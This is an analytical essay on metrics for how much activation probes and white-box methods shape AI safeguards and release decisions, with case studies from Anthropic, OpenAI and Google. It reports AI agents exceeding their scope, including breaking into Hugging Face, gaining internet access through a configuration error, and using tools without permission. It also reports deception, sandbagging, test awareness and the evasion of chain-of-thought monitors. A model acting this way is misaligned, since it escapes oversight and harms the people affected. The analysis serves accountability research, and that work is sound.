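An outside organisation may draft part of a system card. For the Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The tests used five tasks and mainly examined whether the model would speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. External testing may make a card more credible, but a coder should count these pages as evidence about capabilities, separate from evidence about safeguards.

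### What outside readers doubt

A page on a weak test counts as much as a page on a strong one, and outside readers have questioned several of the tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the Opus 4.6 system card, argues that formal tests can no longer establish much and that decisions rest on impressions and improvised judgements.

One example is Anthropic's test for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic trained on paraphrased reasoning and found no loss of performance, which suggests that the exact wording wasn't carrying a secret code. But the test used competition mathematics problems, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* points out in the second part of its commentary that a model has nothing to hide there. The criticism seems right as far as it goes. The result is evidence against a code the model uses all the time, but not against one it uses only when it has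 a reason to deceive. A space metric would count in full the roughly two pages this test gets.

In the same commentary, thezvi questions how Anthropic checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The check used a sample of 1,000 transcripts and depended heavily on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, but thezvi doubts this will remain true, especially in the most dangerous cases.

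White-box analysis partly answers this objection because it can detect things the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a tool that found unspoken awareness of being tested in the model under discussion. Because the tool's training doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful to what the model is computing, they checked their case studies with other methods. A few pages of findings checked this way are probably worth more than a long chapter of unchecked ones.

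In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that the model has outgrown the tests of its autonomy and that Anthropic relies on general impressions instead. Anthropic had already conceded part of this in the Opus 4.5 card, where it wrote that dangerous capabilities were getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its evaluations might have to depend more on expert judgement. METR's testing of later models is a partial remedy because it adds judgement from outside Anthropic.

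Criticism of OpenAI has focused more on what its cards omit. thezvi called the GPT-5.5 card thin and doubted that its tests would catch a new alignment problem. More pages would help only if they reported better tests. In September, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning makes the card more informative, but it slightly lowers the share of space given to any internals-based material, which is what this metric measures.

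### Comparability and padding

The metric is practical because system cards are public and dated, and anyone can check the count. It works best within one developer's cards when the headings stay the same. Anthropic used the heading "White-box analyses of model internals" for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and the sections run to 11, 5 and 4 pages respectively. The drop from 11 pages to 5 is too large to be a rounding error, so Anthropic's reporting changed, but the count can't explain why. Anthropic may have done less of this work, or the methods may have become routine enough to need less explanation.

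A developer could very easily inflate the share of a card given to white-box material. Adding about five pages of charts to the white-box section of the Opus 5 card would double its share without affecting any user. Cutting the 43-page capabilities chapter would raise the share from 2.6 to 3.3 percent with no change to the white-box material. Padding is unlikely to create the appearance of dominance, because white-box material would need about 183 extra pages to reach half of the card. But it could easily create an apparent trend, which is what someone comparing a developer's cards over time would be looking for.

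## Decision records: whether a safeguard can stop a release

The last candidate metric scores a safeguard on whether its absence, or a bad result from it, would make the developer hold a model back. This avoids giving credit to a method that fills a chapter but that none of the developer's decisions depend on. At OpenAI, activation classifiers are part of at least one binding rule. But when the company cancelled a launch in September 2026, its published reasons all came from tests of the model's behavior.

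### Four strengths of gate

"Can stop a release" covers claims of very different strength. The table sets out four of them and applies them to OpenAI's activation classifiers.

| Strength | What has to be true | OpenAI's activation classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The developer cites the safeguard when explaining a release decision | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Required | A written rule makes the safeguard a condition of training, internal use or release | Yes, as the first stage of required monitoring |
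| Absence has stopped work | The developer halted something because the safeguard was missing | Possibly, in August 2026 |
| Result has changed a launch | A finding from the safeguard delayed, altered or cancelled a release | Not according to OpenAI's published reasons |

A mention of an internals-based method in a decision record is weak evidence that the method affected the decision. In the Astra system card, OpenAI summarises an internal Safeguards Report that informed its Safety Advisory Group and leadership when they judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. The summary covers activation classifiers along with refusals, red-teaming, account bans and vetted access. It reports the misuse monitors' performance only for the whole system, so readers can't tell how much the classifiers contributed to that judgement.

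All four strengths apply to decisions about a whole model, which are separate from decisions to block a single response. A white-box study could lead a developer to cancel a launch even if the study's methods are never run on a user's request.

OpenAI's internal monitoring has much more authority than a safeguard that can only withhold an answer, but it can't block a release. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. (eWeek describes the process as halted "immediately" at that point, which makes the rule sound more automatic than it is.) A probe can start this sequence and so lead to a training run being stopped, but the run may continue once the teams have dealt with the problem.

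### OpenAI's monitoring rule

The rule dates from the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models it meant to deploy.

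On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even while it is still inside the company.

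On 18 August, OpenAI published its requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools on 7 August. Earlier monitoring had focused on the workloads OpenAI thought riskiest and had missed some runs that used tools. The new system starts with activation classifiers, so the required monitoring includes an internals-based method.

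It is less clear that OpenAI requires the classifiers themselves. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, describes "universal monitoring" for Astra, in which monitors evaluate the model's chain of thought. It doesn't mention activations. OpenAI also sends some internal traffic to a model-based reviewer without first running a probe on it. A developer could probably satisfy a rule worded this way with text monitors alone, if it paid for the extra compute.

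It is unclear whether missing monitoring ever stopped work on Astra. In the system card, OpenAI lists universal monitoring among Astra's internal safeguards and reports that it paused workloads that didn't comply with them. But the announcement of 7 August presents monitoring as already in place across all agentic uses of Astra, while the paused activities were those that fell short of the security controls. By 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was waiting to move them to more secure environments. The simplest reading is that most of them were waiting for isolation rather than monitoring. A few may have been waiting for monitoring too, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

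An earlier case links monitoring to access more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed in ways existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after it began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. It also built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and gave users more control. Monitoring was therefore one of several conditions, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its summary of the episode whether the monitors read activations.

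The pause in September has the same ambiguity. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after security testing, fixes, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Someone could point to the monitoring and credit probes with the stop, but could also credit the network restrictions.

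### Astra's alignment tests

OpenAI's behavioural tests are better documented as gates. Before making Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent, the company introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, along with an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI hasn't published whether any version of Astra failed these evaluations.

OpenAI fairly explicitly bases its confidence in the public release on Astra being more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In one test, researchers planted a vulnerable service next to a very hard hacking task, so that the model could cheat by attacking the wrong target. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on that service in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another test, Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64 percent of runs, compared with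 19 percent for Astra. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. A monitor that reads the chain of thought flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's.

All of this evidence comes from actions and text, as does most of the considerable evidence on the other side. Astra was much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When instructed to write its reasoning in a certain way, such as only in lowercase, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases with reasoning of medium length, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. A model with this skill may be able to hide things from chain-of-thought monitors. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions against out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated cyber tests when its instructions didn't mention internet access, although this fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions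 ruled it out more explicitly.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It found that Astra often showed awareness of being tested, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning roughly that Astra could evade monitors when told to but seemed less inclined than Sol to do anything it would need to hide.

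White-box evidence would have been most useful for this problem. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, researchers can try suppressing its internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, and see whether the good behaviour continues. In its published case for Astra, OpenAI instead looks for signs of test awareness in the chain of thought, which the model had learned to control.

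### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about its work (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, in The Business Times). Reuters also cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal testing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission.

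These are all observations of behaviour. No internals-based evidence appears in either account.

Under the August rule, any evaluation of GPT-6.1 Astra with tools should have run under monitoring that begins with activation classifiers, so these probes may well have been the first to flag some of the transcripts that worried the researchers. Probes could have made the failures quicker to find, but the decision probably didn't depend on them. Without probes, a tester can still discover that a model used a tool without permission, or misreported what it did, by comparing its actions with its instructions and its final message.

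Findings about a model's capabilities have also changed launches. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the delay to the original Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, in June, and quotes an Anthropic manager who called that release "deliberately more conservative". In these cases the developer found that a model was dangerous enough to need more protection, so the decision can't be credited to any particular kind of safeguard.

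### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic sets its conditions for releasing a model in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Models that reach certain capability thresholds must meet the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards for security and deployment.

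In October 2024, Anthropic described a four-layer plan for meeting the deployment standard: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding". AINews reports that it went on to develop increasingly sophisticated input and output classifiers to meet the standard. So the standard seems to require adequate protection, and real-time classifiers look like the way Anthropic chose to provide it.

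A probe now does part of that screening. The 2024 plan called for a classifier that updates its score as the model writes each token, which is how the probe in Anthropic's January 2026 system works. The policy's public change log has no entry about the probe replacing a text classifier, which suggests that the policy doesn't require a particular screening technology. If so, Anthropic could go back to a text classifier without amending the policy, and the lack of a probe wouldn't block a release as long as something else did the screening.

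The policy has also become less binding. For version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote about some measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require this. Such a discretionary pause is harder to score than a rule because the policy doesn't specify what would trigger it.

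White-box findings are part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, so they at least inform launch decisions. Two of them, the increased deception in the Opus 4.7 steering experiment and the unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6, were worrying enough that they might have delayed or blocked a release. Anthropic released both models, and it remains an open question whether these or any other white-box findings have delayed an Anthropic launch or changed a model's training or safeguards before release.

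### Google DeepMind and safety cases

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Under the framework's February 2025 version, a model that reached one of Google's critical capability levels could go on general release only after an internal governance body judged its safety case adequate.

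This requirement can stop a release, but the argument has to pass as a whole, so a probe could supply some of the evidence without being necessary. Google has deployed probes on Gemini, but that doesn't show whether they affect launch decisions. It is unclear whether such evidence has ever held up a Gemini release, and equally unclear for Anthropic's models.

### When everything is required, nothing dominates

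If a developer will release a model only when five safeguards are all in place, each safeguard can stop the release. All five then get the maximum score on this metric, so it cannot show whether any one of them dominates.

The Shapley value, used earlier to divide credit for stopping attacks, makes the same point in numbers. Imagine adding the five safeguards in every possible order. The release becomes possible only when the last one arrives, and each of them comes last in a fifth of the orders. With n required safeguards, each therefore gets a share of

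1/n

whether it stops nine attacks in ten or none at all. A trivial paperwork check that the developer insists on gets as much credit as the best detector in the stack.

A more informative approach is to ask how long each requirement delayed the work. If tᵢ is the time at which safeguard i is ready, the delay that it alone causes is

(latest t of all the safeguards) − (latest t of the others)

Suppose better isolation takes 14 days, expanded monitoring takes 10, and new alignment tests take 6, so work resumes on day 14. Dropping the isolation requirement would have saved four days, and dropping either of the others would have saved nothing. If monitoring had also taken 14 days, no single requirement would count as causing a delay on this measure, even though work stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's pauses in August and September also involved several improvements at once, and without dates for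 each one, nobody can tell which one delayed the restart.

A gate that has never failed a model is also hard to tell apart from one that doesn't work. If every model passed the test at a developer's six launches, the true chance of failing could still be as high as 39 percent (the 95 percent upper limit, treating the launches as independent). Independence is doubtful because developers know the test is coming and may retrain a model until it passes. The public record would then show no failures even though the test did a great deal of good, and it would look the same if the test were so easy that no model could fail it.

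Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed its alignment tests only because it failed late, after OpenAI had planned a launch. OpenAI will keep the same base model for later GPT-6 models and use reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour it wanted. If a successor passes, someone who reads only its system card might conclude that the alignment tests never mattered.

### The counterfactual test

People usually want to know whether the decision would have been different without a particular piece of evidence. If OpenAI would have made the same choice without any probe results, the probes did not influence it, even if they appeared prominently in the paperwork.

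Whether OpenAI's activation classifiers are essential depends on what would replace them, as with removing a probe from a cascade. If OpenAI switched them off without replacing them, the monitoring system would lose its first stage, and tool-using work on Astra might have to stop under the company's own rule. By that comparison, the classifiers are close to essential. If a text monitor took over, work would continue at greater cost, so the classifiers would be replaceable. The comparison with a text monitor is usually fairer.

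Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But it tested the safeguards together, so the result doesn't show whether the activation classifiers were needed. A repeat of the test with those classifiers switched off would be much more useful here, and OpenAI could presumably run one, since it has both the transcripts and the classifiers.

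Outsiders can approximate the test by striking out every claim in a safety case that rests on internals-based evidence and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This works only if the case is well argued, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the quality of argument in current alignment safety cases, drawing on the methods of industries with longer experience of safety assurance. Even a perfectly argued safety case may not show what persuaded the people who made the decision, because it records only what justifies that decision. An executive might have been reassured by a demonstration that the document omits, or might have decided months earlier.

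Most readers face a more basic problem, which is that the evidence is private. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report internal. Anthropic now shares its Risk Reports somewhat more widely. According to the change log for version 3.4 of its policy, external reviewers must collectively evaluate the entire unredacted report, at least 200 employees must have access to it, and the public version must indicate where Anthropic has removed material. Those reviewers could come closer than anyone else outside the company to applying the counterfactual test. They would still need to know what the decision-makers would have done with different evidence, and there may be no record of that.

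### Nominal gates and movable thresholds

The easiest way to game this metric is to formally require something the developer already does. A company that runs a probe on every model can add "activation probe in place" to its launch checklist, which moves the probe from mentioned to required without making users any safer. Faking the third strength is harder because the developer has to accept a real delay, although a short pause on unimportant work would be enough.

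A gate can also exist in name only because the safeguard it checks for has vulnerabilities. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review took place earlier in 2026 and may have preceded the August rule. Even so, a workload with such a vulnerability could have passed a check for "monitoring in place".

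Thresholds are another weak point. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI hasn't published the bar. For the original Astra, the published alignment results mostly compare the model with Sol and don't state a pass mark, so readers can't tell whether getting round warnings in 19 percent of runs passed comfortably or barely. OpenAI built several of these tests after Astra had finished training. That is a sensible precaution against training a model to pass a particular test, but it means OpenAI couldn't have set pass marks for those tests before training ended.

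The same applies to a promise in the Astra card that could eventually make internals-based methods decisive. OpenAI writes that it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises, and it names activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is investigating. The limit would be a strong gate if it were public. Because it is not, nobody outside the company can tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors, came to it.

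Developers also write the policies meant to bind them, and can revise a requirement when it is about to apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the change removed a condition just before the company would have had to meet it.

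In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed several shortfalls, including a round of evaluations that finished three days later than its policy allowed. The public knows about these shortfalls only because Anthropic reported them. The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. The policy had also required a safety margin that the company's tests couldn't reliably establish, and the new version acknowledges this. Both changes are defensible, but they brought the policy closer to what the company had been doing.

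Revisions can also make rules stricter. When OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, it had just extended monitoring to previously unmonitored work. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy, which Anthropic makes easier by publishing marked-up copies, but they can't tell from the comparison which test results the company had seen before it made the change.

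To make its release gates credible, a developer could give an outside reviewer a short statement before testing begins. The statement would list each piece of evidence the developer plans to use and the result that would make it delay or cancel the release. The reviewer could publish the statement after the launch. If the statement listed probes or white-box analysis without such a result, that would mean this evidence could never have stopped the release.

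## All the metrics applied to the same systems

Anthropic's activation probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens 100 percent of traffic but uses only about 0.09 percent of the safeguard compute, an estimate based on the Gemma models. If "dominate" means having a share of more than half, the probe dominates the cascade when measured by traffic but plays almost no part in it when measured by compute. Results on the other metrics fall in between, and outsiders can't calculate many of them for OpenAI or Google.

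### Four systems side by side

In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the paper, card summary or announcement that describes the system.

| | Anthropic: cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI: internal monitoring | Google: research cascade for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's share of safeguard compute | About 0.09% (illustrative) | – | Below 0.1% (estimate) | Below about 0.5% |
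| Share of traffic the probe screens | 100% | – | All of some workloads, none of others | 100% of test prompts |
| Share settled on the probe's score alone | About 94.5% | – | At most 95% | About 92% |
| Probe's weight in a combined score | 0.55 | – | – | None, because the scores never mix |
| Refusals on the probe's score alone | None | None: a separate check decides | None: the probe only escalates | Possible, share unknown |
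| Named techniques, strict and lenient counts | 1 of 2; 1 of 3 | 1 of 3; 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 in OpenAI's own list | Undefined; 1 of 1 |
| System-card space, without white-box analysis | 0 to 1% in later cards | 0 to 2.5% | – | – |
| Release gate | Policy requires protection, but apparently not a probe | – | First stage of required monitoring | – |
| Protection lost if the probe goes and the rest stays | – | – | – | – |

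Anthropic's figures differ so much because each has a different denominator. Out of a million exchanges, the probe scores all of them and lets about 945,000 through without a further check. The other 55,000 go to the external classifier, and the combined score leads to about 500 refusals. The probe's share is therefore very large when measured in exchanges. Measured in operations it is tiny, because the classifier needs so many more per token, even though it reads only one exchange in 18. (These rates come from December 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment. That normally means it scored live traffic without acting on the results.)

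The probe can settle nearly all exchanges alone because a low score ends the check, but it can never refuse one alone because a high score only starts another check. It can still have a large effect on refusals. If the threshold for the combined score were zero and the probe gave an exchange a logit of 6, the classifier would need a logit below about −7.3, which means near-certainty that the exchange is harmless, to prevent a refusal. An evaluator could also average the probe's weight over all traffic, counting it as 1 where the probe decides alone and 0.55 elsewhere. This gives 97.5 percent, which is as defensible as 55 percent or zero.

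Much of this pattern comes from the probe's position in the cascade rather than its use of activations. The text classifier that used to be the first stage also screened everything and settled about 90 percent of traffic by itself, but it used most of the safeguard compute. Coverage is therefore the same for both designs, and compute share shows only how much computation each one needs.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 gives some figures for the whole stack, but they can't be divided between the activation classifiers and the other layers. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (Nvidia A100 equivalent) on an automated search for jailbreaks. The only certain coverage figure is Luna's, which is zero because Luna has no activation classifiers.

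Two cost comparisons give a rough upper limit on the probe's share of compute at Google. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers, and that the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. If both comparisons are with Flash, the probe accounts for at most 50/10,000 of the cascade's cost, or 0.5 percent. Unlike Anthropic's probe, Google's can flag a prompt by itself when its score is high enough, so it ranks higher on final authority, although its share of traffic in the deployed version of Gemini is unknown.

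### Rating the metrics

The last row of this table rates the controlled tests that serve as the yardstick for the five candidates.

| Metric | Validity | Observability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safeguard compute | Good for cost, poor for protection: good and bad linear probes score almost the same | Poor: developers keep the bill private, and Anthropic's relative figures are an exception | Fair: redundant probes use real compute, though accounting choices cost nothing |
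| Share of traffic screened | Good for reach, poor for protection: a probe that never fires can score 100% | Poor: outsiders depend on the developer's logs | Poor: an idle probe uses almost no compute |
| Number of disclosed techniques | Poor: weak and strong safeguards count equally | Good: anyone can read the lists, though coders will disagree | Very poor: rewording a list is enough |
| Share of system-card space | Poor: most of the space covers research done before release | Good: cards are public and dated | Very poor: extra charts add pages |
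| Whether a safeguard can stop a release | Fair for authority, poor for protection: all required safeguards tie | Fair for written rules, poor for the reasons behind decisions | Fair if the score depends on a real delay, poor if a written rule is enough |
| Layer-removal test | Good for the attacks in the test | Poor: someone has to reconfigure the stack and attack it | Fair: the result depends on who picks the attacks and what replaces the layer |

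Outsiders can fully calculate only two of the candidate metrics, disclosed techniques and card space. Both are based on documents the developer writes, so the developer can change either one by editing text.

It takes very little work to change most of the metrics without changing protection. One extra sentence can raise the count of techniques, and one new line on a launch checklist can add a release gate. Someone who already has the data could double a card's white-box share in perhaps a day by adding charts. OpenAI could raise Luna's traffic share from zero to 100 percent by adding an idle probe, which would cost almost nothing to run.

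Raising the compute share by adding probes takes more computation. Anthropic would have to double the system's compute to reach one half with redundant probes. The whole system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running the protected model, so doubling it would add roughly another 1 percent. Counting the protected model's own computation would change the share without any extra computation, so the definition has to exclude it.

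A tester can also inflate a layer-removal result simply by switching off Anthropic's probe and putting nothing in its place. Stating in advance what will replace the probe prevents this.

### Who can see what

The public can see documents and any rates a developer publishes. An auditor with access to logs, configuration files and computing bills could also calculate the shares of compute and traffic, probably easily. Staff have the same records and can also ask colleagues what influenced a launch decision.

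A layer-removal result, by contrast, exists only if someone has run the test. If the developer hasn't, an auditor won't find the result even with complete access to the developer's documents. The auditor then needs permission to change a copy of the stack and attack it, or enough influence to make the developer do so.

| Route | Share of compute | Share of traffic | Layer-removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
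| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Only if relevant to the developer's own framework | Only if the framework promises screening | No duty to run one |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can ask | The Commission can ask | Possible, but the Act doesn't mention them |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably visible, but hard to publish | Probably visible | Possible, none announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Outside the announced tasks | Partly, through monitoring records | Possible in a planned METR assessment |

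### Illinois and the European Union

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). From 2028, the act requires companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the US with a third-party audit requirement, although a draft federal bill would also require audits.

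The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Under these terms, an auditor could see compute bills and traffic logs if they are relevant to the audit.

That proviso matters because the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law and with its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit doesn't evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate. The auditor has to check coverage if the developer's framework includes a promise to screen all traffic to a model with a probe, but may have nothing to count if the developer promises only suitable mitigations. Developers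 have some reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because breaking their own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework. This should deter developers from inventing coverage figures, but they could still add a true, unimportant sentence to their list of safeguards.

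The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials receive the redacted version too. The Act exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that they were expected to hold some, but it gives them no explicit right to demand one. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the state, so an employee in such a role who knew that a promised probe had been switched off could report it under that protection.

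The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. The Commission can request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these models.

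In principle, this is the strongest legal route to a layer-removal test, because the Commission could ask for access with and without a given safeguard. But the power covers evaluations of the model, and it is debatable how far it extends to removing parts of the surrounding system. The Act's confidentiality rules would probably also keep the detailed results from the public.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

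The voluntary pledges could go further than either law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. He argued that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the safeguards practices it claims to, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These evaluators could read the logs to establish what share of traffic is screened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

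Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. METR may therefore learn the probe's share of compute but be unable to publish it.

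In November, METR published a study, separate from the embedded programme, that used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. The case for secrecy is weaker for safeguard compute, at least as a ratio, because Anthropic has already published the relative compute of four classifier systems and a probe's share would reveal little more.

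OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, another firm that evaluates AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that all four get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study, among other questions, whether reasoning relevant to subverting OpenAI's controls would be detectable. That concerns how well monitoring works, but Apollo doesn't mention testing each layer separately.

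Two follow-up projects could go further. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do an assessment in early 2027 that includes information on how evaluation results inform release decisions, which bears directly on the release-gate metric. METR may also do a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, though METR and OpenAI haven't agreed on its scope. That assessment would be a good opportunity to test the stack without its activation classifiers.

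thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the main task in Amodei's proposal. The commentary also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher who saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised employee-like access. The objection seems fair on the announced terms, although these are pilots and the terms may improve.

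Limits on publication are a further obstacle at both companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and Anthropic says its past evaluators control what they publish. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that when METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system earlier, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. If the results of a layer-removal test appeared only in the longer report, outsiders wouldn't learn them.

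### Four ways to combine the metrics

If no single metric is good enough, one option is to combine them. The table scores Anthropic's probe out of 100 on each of the five candidate metrics, with a low and a high reading of the same evidence.

| Metric | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safeguard compute | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of traffic screened | 100 | 100 |
| Disclosed techniques | 33 | 50 |
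| System-card space | 0 | 7 |
| Release gate | 0 | 100 |
| Simple average | 27 | 51 |

The high reading counts only techniques that pass the strict coding rule, includes the white-box analysis in the Claude Opus 4.5 card, and treats the probe as required because it does part of the screening that Anthropic relies on to meet its policy. All three choices are defensible, though the last is generous.

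The probe dominates by traffic but not by compute, so an author who reports a single headline number can choose the metric that supports the verdict they prefer. With a single number, readers can at least see which metric the author chose.

**Requiring several metrics to hold at once** gives results that depend on how many must hold and whether a score of exactly 50 counts. If all five must reach 50, the probe fails under either reading. Any linear probe in a cascade like this would also fail, because it uses a tiny share of the compute. If three of the five must reach 50, the probe fails on the low reading but passes on the high one, where traffic, techniques and the release gate all reach 50. If the three must exceed 50, the probe fails on the high reading too, because its score for techniques is exactly 50.

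A **weighted index** has the same problem in a less visible form. With equal weights, the probe scores 27 on the low reading and 51 on the high reading, which is just past the halfway mark. The low reading would also pass if traffic had more than about 45 percent of the weight and the other four metrics shared the rest equally. The type of average matters too. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, prevents a high score on one metric from fully offsetting a low score on another. The United Nations adopted this method for its Human Development Index in 2010. Here it reduces the high reading from 51 to about 13 and the low reading from 27 to zero.

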